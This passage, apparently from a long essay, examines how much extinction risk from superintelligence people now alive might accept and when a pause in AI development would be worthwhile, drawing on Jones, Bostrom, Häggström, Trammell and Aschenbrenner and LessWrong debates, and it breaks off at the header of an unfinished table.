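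Jones's planner counts people not yet born, but births enter the equations only by lowering the discount rate. A planner who ignored the unborn and discounted at 1 per cent would get the same table. The two planners' results differ when Jones gives the future more weight. As a longtermist might expect, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth with γ at 2 then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too.

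That last figure does not necessarily contradict Bostrom's argument that a large future makes safety paramount, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Never using it would deny longer lives to every later generation, while a delay would deny them only to the people who die before it ends. Jones himself says that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, written for effective altruists, adds to his model a choice of how long to pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that an error in the code had hidden better solutions, and that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

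The loss from a year's delay follows from Jones's equations, though he doesn't calculate it. Postponing the 10 per cent growth path by a year reduces its value from 341.7 units to 341.0, a loss of 0.19 per cent. When the remaining risk is small, cutting it by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about five years. The table repeats this calculation for other benefits, with γ at 2 throughout. Its last row uses Bostrom's assumption that people would live 1,400 more years on average.

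| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 4.9% | 5 years |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 7.1% | 3.6 years |
| 10 per cent growth, half the death rate | 29% | 19 months |
| 10 per cent growth, 1,400 more years of life | 50% | 1 year |

If AI would only make people rich, the reply hardly needs to count future generations. The reduction in risk needed to make a two-year pause worthwhile for people alive today would then be less than half a percentage point. The case for haste based on people alive today depends on AI greatly lengthening their lives.

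Jones notes that his model also favours taking risks because its planner treats a certainty that 10 per cent of people die as no better or worse than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same danger in both cases. Many people think the chance of everyone dying is much worse. They would accept less risk than the tables allow, though part of their reason may be that they care about future people.

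### When to stop waiting

A rule for when to launch needs only two quantities, the yearly chance h of dying from causes that a successful AI would remove and the chance P that a launch succeeds. Someone who wants only to be alive after a successful launch should maximise the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by P. Waiting helps as long as P's yearly percentage growth exceeds h, and the time to launch is when the two are equal. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, traces this comparison to a 2021 piece by Damon Binder and to Bostrom's 2026 paper.

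Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The rule then says to launch when the risk has fallen to about h ÷ (h + 0.105). The answer depends heavily on what a person is afraid of losing:

| What h measures | Yearly chance | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes (illustrative) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Death of a living person, at today's death rate | just under 0.8% | 7% |
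| Death of a living person, with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 19% |

If the starting risk is 20 per cent, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years, about three times as long as someone who counts only living people at today's death rate. A government that feared defeat in a war might set h higher still. With h at 5 per cent, it would launch at a risk of 32 per cent. Safety research that lowered the risk from 40 per cent to 30 could therefore lead it to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

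The other dangers that AI might remove also belong in h. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that a society which stands still remains at risk if any dangerous technology already exists, though economists usually assume it is perfectly safe. Faster progress can then reduce the total risk by producing remedies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. This could matter a great deal for humanity's long-run future, but it adds little to the case for haste for people now alive. On the figures that Shulman and Thornley use, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together carry a risk of about 0.08 per cent a year. If five in nine people die when one happens, each person's yearly chance of dying that way is about 0.05 per cent, and ordinary death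 is about fifteen times more likely.

The date of the catastrophe matters more. In Bostrom's model and in Jones's second one, a failed launch kills everyone immediately, and time discounting favours caution when success would bring very long lives. But if the catastrophe came decades after AI had made life better, people who discount the future could prefer AI even if it were certain to wipe them out eventually, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Suppose that AI made every year twice as good, prevented all other deaths, and then killed everyone on a known date. Without discounting, people with 40 years left would need more than 20 such years to come out ahead. With 3 per cent discounting and a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year without AI, fewer than 11 would be enough.

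Gan models a danger that builds up over time, partly from having a powerful system in use and partly from each step to a stronger one. He takes his risk of catastrophe at full speed, 75 per cent, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly danger and also guarantee that no milestone would arrive more than a year late. One policy that meets both conditions is to devote all computing power to safety research first and then repeat the full-speed path, so that every milestone arrives the same number of months late. The lab has more chips by then, so the repeated path takes up a smaller share of them and the rest can be used for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to work, the risk falls to 8 per cent and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

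Counting only living people, a year's delay must remove at least 0.75 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. In Gan's example it removes 67, so living people would be foolish to refuse it. But Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from other people's judgement, and he says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the starting risk were 5 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove almost a sixth of it to be worthwhile.

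### The chance of much longer lives

These calculations assume the benefits of success, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would defeat ageing in time for people now alive. Suppose, ignoring wealth, that a successful launch has a chance c of giving everyone 1,400 more years and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they can already expect. At today's death rate, waiting a year then reduces each person's expected life by about 10c years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 14c + 0.4(1 − c) years. The second term is included because avoiding extinction also protects ordinary lives.

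If c is 10 per cent, the percentage point is worth about 21 months of delay, compared with 17 if c is 100 per cent, so a person who thinks the end of ageing unlikely has nearly as much reason to hurry as one who is sure of it. If c is 1 per cent, the lowest chance Bostrom thought reasonable in 2003, the percentage point is worth more than five years. If c is 0.1 per cent, it is worth about forty years, longer than most adults now alive have left.

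## Would people now alive want this risk taken?

So far, every estimate for people now alive has measured their stake in years of life or in money. People care about other things too, and some stand to gain far more from haste than others. When Bostrom posted his 2026 paper on LessWrong, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share his old fear of extinction. They objected less to his arithmetic than to the idea that a society could decide what to do by adding up life-years.

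### What people care about besides their own years

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, commented beneath the post that ordinary people have wishes that a count of healthy years doesn't capture. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may even want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but thought AI might well make the world easier to understand, since most people already live among devices they don't understand. Concern for children is a reason to wait, because children have the longest lives ahead of them without AI, but people also love their parents and grandparents, who gain from moving quickly. In the paper, he guesses that the two roughly cancel. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he might or might not write.

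A grandmother's love for her grandson gives her a reason to favour delaying AI, and his love for her gives him a reason to favour haste, so the two offset each other. If she also hopes for descendants she will never meet, she has a further reason to favour delay that nothing offsets, because those descendants do not exist yet and so cannot want haste for her sake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was much harsher. He compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it, and he called that "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom's simplest model partly supports this objection. Suppose medieval alchemists had brewed an elixir with a 1 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 99 per cent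 chance of killing them all. People with 30 years left would have expected only 14 years from it, so they should have refused. With a 3 per cent chance of success, they would have expected 42 years, so on life expectancy alone they should have drunk it, even though almost certainly nobody would have been born since.

Another commenter replied that Habryka was wrong to treat a person-affecting view as selfish. Some people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold it, because creating new happy people does not seem altruistic to them while existing people suffer. The view can also take humanity's future into account. If living people want humanity to last, a person-affecting view that respects people's aims as well as their experiences will count extinction as a loss. Habryka said he had meant only the version that counts welfare alone. The two sides were closer on this point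 than their language suggested, and Kulveit's complaint that the paper combines a concern for living people with a very thin idea of what is good for them still stands.

Counting people's concern for humanity's survival changes the answer little unless that concern is very strong. Suppose each person values humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as w extra years of life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth 14 + w ÷ 100 years to each of them. A year's delay still loses each of them about ten years at today's death rate, but it doesn't lower humanity's chance of survival. If w is zero, the percentage point is worth 17 months of delay, as before. If w is 40, about the number of years they have left, it is worth only about two weeks more. To double the 17 months, they would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 1,400 years of their own lives.

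Concern for humanity's survival lengthens the acceptable delay much more for someone who doubts that AI would extend life. If the chance of 1,400 more years is only 1 per cent, valuing humanity's survival at 40 years raises the acceptable delay from a little over five years to more than nine. The LessWrong reader who re-ran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy also ran it for people willing to give up half. These people would wait at least 28 years in every case, and where the starting risk was 20 per cent or less, they could still expect more than 550 years of life.

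#### Indifference or a smaller concern

Bostrom defended his starting point partly by pointing to what governments do. He wrote that voters and ministers give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and not much even to living foreigners, so public decisions usually rest on a narrower view than the one he analysed. Habryka answered that governments make climate policy for decades ahead and expect nuclear waste stores to hold for centuries. He was confident that practically any elected politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end of their lives.

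Bostrom conceded that no government follows a single moral theory. He claimed only that "benefit currently existing citizens" is a less bad description of what governments do than a neutral concern for everyone who might ever live. Governments spend far more on amenities for the present population than on nuclear waste or the climate, and because they also leave large debts, their net spending on future generations may be negative. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

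Both claims can be true. Bostrom compared two descriptions, neither of which fits well, and the better one may still be a poor guide to what people want. In the infertility example, no living person would lose a year of life, so it tests the disputed point directly. Anyone who finds that prospect terrible already cares about something outside the model. But public budgets suggest that this concern is modest, and a modest concern changes the answer only slightly for people who expect AI to give them centuries of life.

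A commenter who favours faster AI went further than Bostrom and argued that people's conduct shows how little they care about posterity. Birth rates are falling nearly everywhere, carbon emissions keep rising, and participants in a psychological study did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The conduct is weak evidence of indifference. A couple who want no children may still be appalled at the thought of nobody having any. Emissions can rise even when every country wants them to fall, because each gains by leaving the cuts to others.

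#### People who do not want a thousand years

The critics also doubted that most people want what superintelligence is supposed to offer. One pointed out that societies give extreme longevity no priority and tend to regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. Another noted that many people, religious or not, think of Icarus or the Tower of Babel when they hear of such a project, and might find its success almost as repellent as its failure.

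For someone who places no value on years beyond an ordinary lifespan, AI is worth no risk unless it improves the ordinary years. If it makes those years twice as good, launching now is better than never launching as long as the risk is below 50 per cent. For someone who wants all 1,400 years, the limit is 97 per cent.

Bostrom discusses a related attitude, which he calls the "full cup": the view that about seventy years fill a life and more would add little. He thinks the idea appeals to people because old age now brings pain, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people making decisions for them underestimated how strongly they wanted to live, and the patients still alive a year later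 would give up even less. This is good evidence that outsiders undervalue life in old age, but the study asked only about giving up months, and people who strongly want to live another year may not want to live another thousand.

### Who gains from haste

People also differ in how long they can afford to wait. Suppose that the risk of launching starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and that success brings 1,400 more years. Suppose also that a person's chance of dying within a year is 0.2 per cent at age 40 and doubles every eight years, which is roughly the pattern in rich countries. People who want only to maximise their own expected years would then choose these dates:

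| Age today | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 years | 2% |
| 40 | 13 years | 5% |
| 60 | 4 years | 13% |
| 70 | 3 weeks | 20% |
| 85 | none | 20% |

The 85-year-old would want an immediate launch at any risk up to 48 per cent. The 20-year-old would do much better to wait than to accept a 20 per cent risk today, because she will very probably still be alive when the risk has fallen to 2 per cent.

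Poverty and misery, like old age, make the risk more worth taking, because people whose lives are bad have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom's tables include a case with 3 per cent discounting and a risk that starts at 80 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. If success would make life twice as good, the best wait is 27 years. If it would make life ten times as good, which someone in desperate poverty might reasonably believe, the best wait is under three months, and the risk at launch is still almost 80 per cent.

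#### Giving priority to the worst off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than a plain sum of everyone's years would, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste and are least able to wait for better odds. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger. The gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

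Suppose people wait one year and the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent. A 20-year-old gains about 29 expected years of life, while an 85-year-old with a one in ten chance of dying that year loses about 86. In a village with ten 20-year-olds for each 85-year-old, waiting adds about 290 years for every 86 it takes away. Going ahead now would be the better choice only if the priority given to the old made each of their years count for more than three of a young person's.

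It is also debatable who the worst off are. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims to it are about equal, which suggests that we should judge how fortunate people are by their total lifespan rather than their current age. By that measure, he expects people of around 80 in rich countries to be the least fortunate, because younger people can look forward to decades of medical progress. Giving priority to the worst off would then again favour speed.

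But he ranks people by the lives they would have without AI, and that ranking reverses if the launch fails. A child who dies in the catastrophe at ten has had far less life than anyone who dies of old age during a pause, so people who give priority to those who end up worst off have a strong reason to protect her first.

#### Who would receive the benefits

These figures assume that everyone gets the longer life. One commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might, in which case the average gain would be about four hours per person. If everyone bears the risk but only one person in ten gets 1,400 years, launching now raises average life expectancy only if the risk is below 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, the risk must be below 25 per cent. In that case the average is also misleading, because 99 people in every hundred would face a large risk of death without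 getting the longer life.

Another commenter feared an outcome worse than exclusion, in which the people who control a successful superintelligence use it to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's basic comparison, between an ordinary life, a very long good one and an early death, leaves out that outcome. If a life in servitude were as bad as the hoped-for life is good, and lasted as long, each percentage point of risk of servitude would cancel out a percentage point of the chance of success and count for twice as much as a percentage point of risk of death.

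### A lottery with 97 losers in every hundred

The most elaborate attack was on the 97 per cent threshold from the now-or-never comparison. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also be read as the expected share of humanity that would die. A commenter used that reading to replace the gamble, in which everyone lives or everyone dies, with an offer to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases. Almost everyone would call the offer an atrocity, but it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors can have children.

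Bostrom replied that the comparison was not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, since it leaves out the distribution of benefits and people's aversion to risk, which he covers elsewhere in the paper. The paper also states that its analysis supports no particular policy. He is right that his fuller models are less extreme. If doubling a life raises its value by only 67 per cent, as he assumes elsewhere, the threshold is 93 per cent. If people also discount the future at 3 per cent a year, it falls to 35 per cent.

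The commenter answered that the same objection applies at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent and the average person can expect to live 774 more years. The equivalent lottery would kill about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom suggested two reasons why the lottery might be worse than the gamble even if the numbers are the same. People who care about equality may mind that a few survivors live for centuries while the others die. But few of them would think that killing the survivors as well would improve matters, so inequality cannot explain much of the horror of the lottery. His other reason is that killing people is different from allowing technological progress to continue. This is more promising, and most people would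 agree with it, but it describes the gamble from the standpoint of a government that decides not to interfere. The company that switches the system on also acts, and it knows that everyone may die as a result.

### Whose permission?

People may take risks with their own lives that others may not impose on them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Informed consent was central to Häggström's 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which he thinks may be too much to ask. But he considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for what he calls the most momentous action in human history.

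Häggström doubts that people now alive would consent to this risk. He writes that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would most likely ask, incredulously, what you had been smoking. Bostrom says in a footnote that what people say they want may differ from what would be best for them, because they may misjudge the risk, care about other people or misunderstand their own interests. Someone could argue from this that a planner who knows better may act for them, but Häggström regards overriding their answers in this way as paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects it when it would mean a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

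Kulveit had raised a similar point about the comparison with surgery. A patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, while in the paper a planner seems to decide for everyone. Bostrom answered that a patient needs to know the odds before deciding, and that his analysis can inform a decision whoever makes it. He expects the actual outcome to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is more useful to ask how the various parties might want to nudge them.

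Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one moral perspective a "deniability clause", which lets him disown reckless conclusions while others quote them. He thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the interests of future generations for a later paper, which a misaligned superintelligence might prevent him from writing. Bostrom says in his defence that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, and that he did the same for the impersonal view in 2003. He also says that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, only as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories share the decision. This defence is reasonable for the body of the paper but weaker for the conclusion, where he states unconditionally that the appropriate analogy is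 surgery, not Russian roulette.

However, a majority vote of humanity would not establish each person's consent, as a patient's signature does. If two-thirds of humanity voted to go ahead, about 2.8 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. A vote is closer to the way a country decides to go to war, and its authority comes from fair procedure. Voters would also disagree about the size of the risk, which some people put at a few per cent and others near certainty, so it would be hard to call their consent informed.

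A vote would probably lead to a later launch than Bostrom's method of adding up years. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the total for people now alive is greatest if the launch waits about ten years, at today's death rate. But half the world's people are younger than about 31, and on the assumptions behind the table of ages, the best wait for a 31-year-old is about 17 years. Even if everybody voted selfishly, and somebody voted on behalf of the children, a proposal to wait 17 years would beat one to wait ten. The old would lose the vote, although each of them has more at stake in the date than any of the young.

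The same demand for consent could apply to a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that nobody has asked dying people whether they want to endanger everyone for a possible cure, but nobody has asked them whether they agree to wait either. Häggström's rule requires majority support for building superintelligence but not for forbidding it. That asymmetry makes sense only if exposing people to a new danger is morally different from leaving them exposed to an old one.

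### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

All the calculations for people now alive treat a death from cancer during a pause and a death from a failed launch as equally bad. In ordinary life, most people regard it as far worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out. If that difference carries over to AI, 62 million deaths in a year of delay are not as bad as 62 million expected deaths from a catastrophe.

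Two commenters on LessWrong argued over whether delaying AI harms the people it might have cured. One, who favours faster AI, wrote that if he gets cancer and someone prevents the cure from arriving in time, that person has harmed him, whatever they call it. The other asked whom he would sue, since a patient can sue the factory whose fumes gave him cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or the official who turned down her grant. The first replied that a pause is like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop him operating, not like retiring, because governments would use force against companies that want to go on.

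The sceptic accepted the case of the surgeon, and said that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, even though nobody has forced him to leave. For the sceptic, what matters is whether the patient has a claim to the help. A patient has a claim to his own surgeon's help, but not to discoveries that scientists have yet to make, unless perhaps public money has already paid for them. A person who forces a scientist to retire therefore wrongs the scientist but not her future patients. The sceptic concluded that a pause leads to more deaths, but that the disease, not the pause, kills these people.

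This puts too much weight on claims. Suppose a stranger is driving to a hospital with a drug that will save five people. He owes them nothing, and they have no right to the drug. Someone who blocks the road out of spite is still to blame for their deaths. But suppose the driver is speeding through a crowded market and is likely to run people over. A police officer who stops him does not wrong the five patients, even if she knows they will die as a result.

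Forcing an AI company to stop is like blocking the road. Whether it resembles what the spiteful stranger did or what the police officer did depends on how dangerous the driving is, and the commenter who favours speed admitted that his case rests largely on the risk being low. The comparison can't settle the dispute without an estimate of the risk, but it suggests that a smaller risk can justify a stop than counting deaths alone would require. An officer may stop a driver who has an even chance of killing one pedestrian, even if the driver would certainly save five patients.

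If all deaths count equally, a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, about 0.075 points is enough. Nobody knows the right multiple, though utilitarians say it is one.

The multiple may also differ between decision-makers. A company that waits avoids a risk of killing everyone and only fails to save those who die in the meantime, so it has the strongest reason to give extra weight to the deaths it might cause. A government that forbids others to go ahead did not create the danger and would not be the one to launch, and its ban actively keeps a possible cure from the sick. The moral difference between causing and allowing deaths therefore supports voluntary restraint by AI companies more clearly than it supports a ban, although a government's duty to protect its citizens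 from being killed by others may still justify one.

Vaccination is a familiar case where people accept causing some deaths to prevent others. Health authorities recommend vaccines that kill a very small number of recipients because the vaccines save many more. They can defend this to each person, since the vaccine improves everyone's chances before anyone knows who will suffer the rare reaction. The same defence applies to an early launch of superintelligence if it improves the prospects of everyone exposed to the risk. It does so for the 85-year-old facing a 20 per cent risk. But the 20-year-old loses 29 expected years if the launch comes now instead of a year later, so nobody can tell her that it is for her own good. A pause is also hard to defend to the 85-year-old on those terms, but it leaves him with a danger he already faced, while the launch exposes her to an additional one.

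## Does a pause only postpone the benefits?

People who support a pause accept that some of the old and sick will die before AI can help them, so that everyone else can have its benefits at lower risk. They assume that the benefits will still come afterwards and that the extra time will make AI safer. Near the end of his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He puts them under the heading "theory of second best", the idea from economics that when the ideal is out of reach, a step towards it can leave people worse off than no step at all.

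### A pause that never ends

Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could harden into a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever calling it permanent. In the earlier comparison, waiting was worth q × (V − D). If z is the chance that the pause never ends, waiting is worth only q × (1 − z) × (V − D). When D is tiny, waiting is better only if

r > q × z.

If the later attempt is almost sure to succeed, a pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more percentage points than the chance that it never ends. With a 2 per cent chance of a permanent ban, the risk must fall by more than two points. If the pause were certain to end, a ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by only one part in a hundred million, on Bostrom's 2003 figures. The two-point threshold assumes that a future without superintelligence is worthless, which is too harsh, since people might still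 cure many diseases and settle space slowly. If such a future were worth half of V, a cut of just over one point would be enough.

On the impersonal view, even a very long ban is tolerable as long as it ends. On Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a thousand-year ban would lose about a millionth of the total future value, provided that nothing else destroyed civilisation in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, the risk over the whole ban would be 63 per cent. A ban lasting more than a few decades would be effectively permanent for people now alive.

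Supporters of a pause can answer that governments could write an end date or a test for lifting the ban into the law. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing superintelligence once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to define the standards precisely. He expects a pause to be less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement wins it by making the idea of superintelligence shameful.

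### Rivals who carry on

If only some developers stop, AI development may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states, or go underground. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into the armed forces, where Bostrom expects less openness, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent alignment work.

Suppose the leading company would launch today at a risk of 10 per cent, and a year's pause would cut this to 7 per cent. Its nearest rival would launch at a risk of 20 per cent. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if it gives the rival less than a 23 per cent chance of launching first.

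Bostrom most favors a pause in which the front-runner uses up its lead taking extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he also says that nobody can currently tell who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

An international ban with effective inspection would deal with rivals, but Bostrom thinks it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Its enforcement system might also grow into a worldwide tyranny. A loosely enforced ban would leave AI development to states that refused to join and signatories that cheated. He sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check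 that the biggest data centres were idle.

A campaign for a pause can also do harm if it fails. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people will take later warnings less seriously. AI companies may unite against their critics and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could instead help, since governments might fund more safety research as an easier alternative to a pause.

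### Computing power that piles up

If a pause stops only the training of new models, engineers will keep improving chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can do at once what they would otherwise have done in stages. Writers on AI call this stored-up capacity an overhang. Bostrom worries that the leap would be more dangerous than steady progress, and that society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, dangerous models could run on ordinary home computers, and nobody could control them.

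A longer pause creates a larger overhang. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, developers can buy about 4 per cent more with the same money after a six-week pause, twice as much after a two-year pause, and about a thousand times as much after a twenty-year pause.

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would prevent most of this, because it also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. But governments would then have to police data centres and research worldwide, and Bostrom fears that kind of control apparatus.

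Governments could limit the pace of AI development after a pause. The chip overhang is even useful in Gan's model, but only because the lab keeps to its old schedule and uses the spare chips for safety research.

### Dangers that last longer

A pause might also prolong dangers that better technology would have removed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this for technology as a whole and conclude that even people who care only about humanity's survival should often welcome faster progress.

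They begin with a yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, that depends on the level of technology, A. Some inventions raise it, such as methods for engineering pathogens, and others lower it, such as vaccines. If Ȧ is the speed of progress, the time humanity spends at each level is proportional to 1 ÷ Ȧ, so the total danger is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ Ȧ dA,

and the chance of surviving it all is e^(−X). Suppose that the dangerous stretch ahead would take a century at the present pace, with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. X is 0.2, and humanity has an 82 per cent chance of getting through. At twice the pace the chance is 90 per cent, and at half the pace it is 67 per cent.

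If the danger never fades, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so moving faster cannot make it more likely. Catastrophe is also certain if technology stands still forever, because humanity then faces the same danger every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats they would presumably not survive one.

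Their second model adds a government that, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, gives up more consumption for safety as people grow richer. Danger again rises and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. Thorstad had criticised the 2020 version for tying danger to consumption. Here danger rises with technology itself, and they believe the model withstands his criticism.

The effect in their illustration is modest. The yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and rising, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to that chance. On the same figures, halting all technological progress for ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. If the halt reduced the risk from AI by more than that, it would still make humanity safer.

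#### When speed is safer

This result holds when danger comes from the technology people already have, but the launch of a superintelligence is a new step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore also consider danger that depends on the speed of progress. If the yearly danger is proportional to speed, the pace doesn't change the total, just as a player of Russian roulette who must pull the trigger a fixed number of times faces the same risk at any pace. If the yearly danger rises with the square of the speed, doubling the pace makes it four times as great for half as long, so the total doubles. In the newer version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they add that the safest growth rate may then be limited, but is still above zero if existing technology poses any danger.

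Faster progress is safer in more cases when a government already spends on safety. Suppose that γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, is 2, and that giving up half of consumption cuts the danger to a quarter. A brief burst of faster progress then lowers the total danger unless the yearly danger rises faster than the cube of the speed of progress. This depends on one safety effort covering many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new pathogens covers every biology lab in a city, but each lab needs its own protective equipment.

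The argument also requires all kinds of progress to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology, while safety measures improve only with time and reduce the danger in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows more slowly than linearly with time, humanity may survive forever. If it grows faster, catastrophe is certain. Supporters of a pause believe something like this about AI. They think alignment research and new institutions need years of work, however fast chips improve.

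The models that include a government also assume that it chooses the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley think actual policy is far from that. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about an early draft, a commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches the opposite result for a world run by AI that doesn't try to reduce existential risks, where faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction.

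*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also objects that hurrying through the dangerous period probably stops making sense if the peak of danger is high enough. This is wrong in the basic model, because a higher peak gives people more reason to spend little time near it. But the objection is right if speed raises the peak, or if people would be willing to stay below it. A society that stopped when its risk of perishing was 0.01 per cent a year would be certain to perish eventually, but it could expect to last 10,000 years.

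Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces danger partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They support measures that target a particular risk and barely slow progress in general. A pause in training the most powerful AI models would fit that description if AI were one technology among many, but not if AI would soon speed up research in every field, as the cost-of-delay warning claims.

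Supporters of delay can also try to reduce the other dangers directly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the argument that humanity would face only the risk from AI if superintelligence came early, but would first face several other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, if it came late. The paper proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom called differential technological development in 2014. Superintelligence could then come later without more dangers coming before it. This requires governments to restrain biotechnology as well as AI, and rivals who carry on are a problem there too.

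### Medicine during the wait

Fewer people die during a pause if medicine improves without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline. If people foresaw it, his fifty-year wait would mean five years at today's death rate and 45 years at about a tenth of it, which together carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years at today's rate.

If all deaths fell by 90 per cent, about 0.08 per cent of people would die each year, hardly more than the 0.07 per cent that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. People alive today would then lose almost no years of life by waiting. They might still want superintelligence fairly soon, because it could make life better and they would rather not wait for that. Bostrom points out that this could make it best to launch without an extremely long delay even if nobody died any more, as long as safety work kept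 making good progress.

Such treatments would help the young far more than the old. At the death rates used for the earlier table of ages, someone who is 40 today has a 90 per cent chance of being alive in twenty years. The chance is 54 per cent at 60 and 3 per cent at 80. Medical progress at that speed would make a pause much easier for most people to accept, but it would not help most of the people with the strongest reason to oppose one.

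A commenter on LessWrong complained that Bostrom calculated how life extension would change the best launch date without estimating how likely life extension is. The chance need not be high to matter. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a treatment developed within twenty years, without superintelligence, would give people 1,400 more years of life. A 40-year-old could then expect about 350 more years if nobody ever launched superintelligence, and launching now would be better than never launching only if the risk were below about 75 per cent, rather than 97 per cent.

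Bostrom considers a breakthrough of this kind more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. A long pause would create that situation, especially if companies could still use existing AI systems for medical research.

### Weeks, years or no end date

The dangers of a pause grow with its length, and proposals differ greatly in length. Yudkowsky and Soares set no end date. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition to superintelligence. If that means altering embryos, the first of them would need about two decades to grow up. In Bostrom's own models, the best pause mostly lasts between a few months and a couple of years.

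The table assumes that superintelligence would have been ready at the start of the delay and would have ended all death as soon as it arrived. These assumptions make every delay look as harmful as possible.

| Length of delay | Deaths meanwhile | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for them |
|---|---|---|
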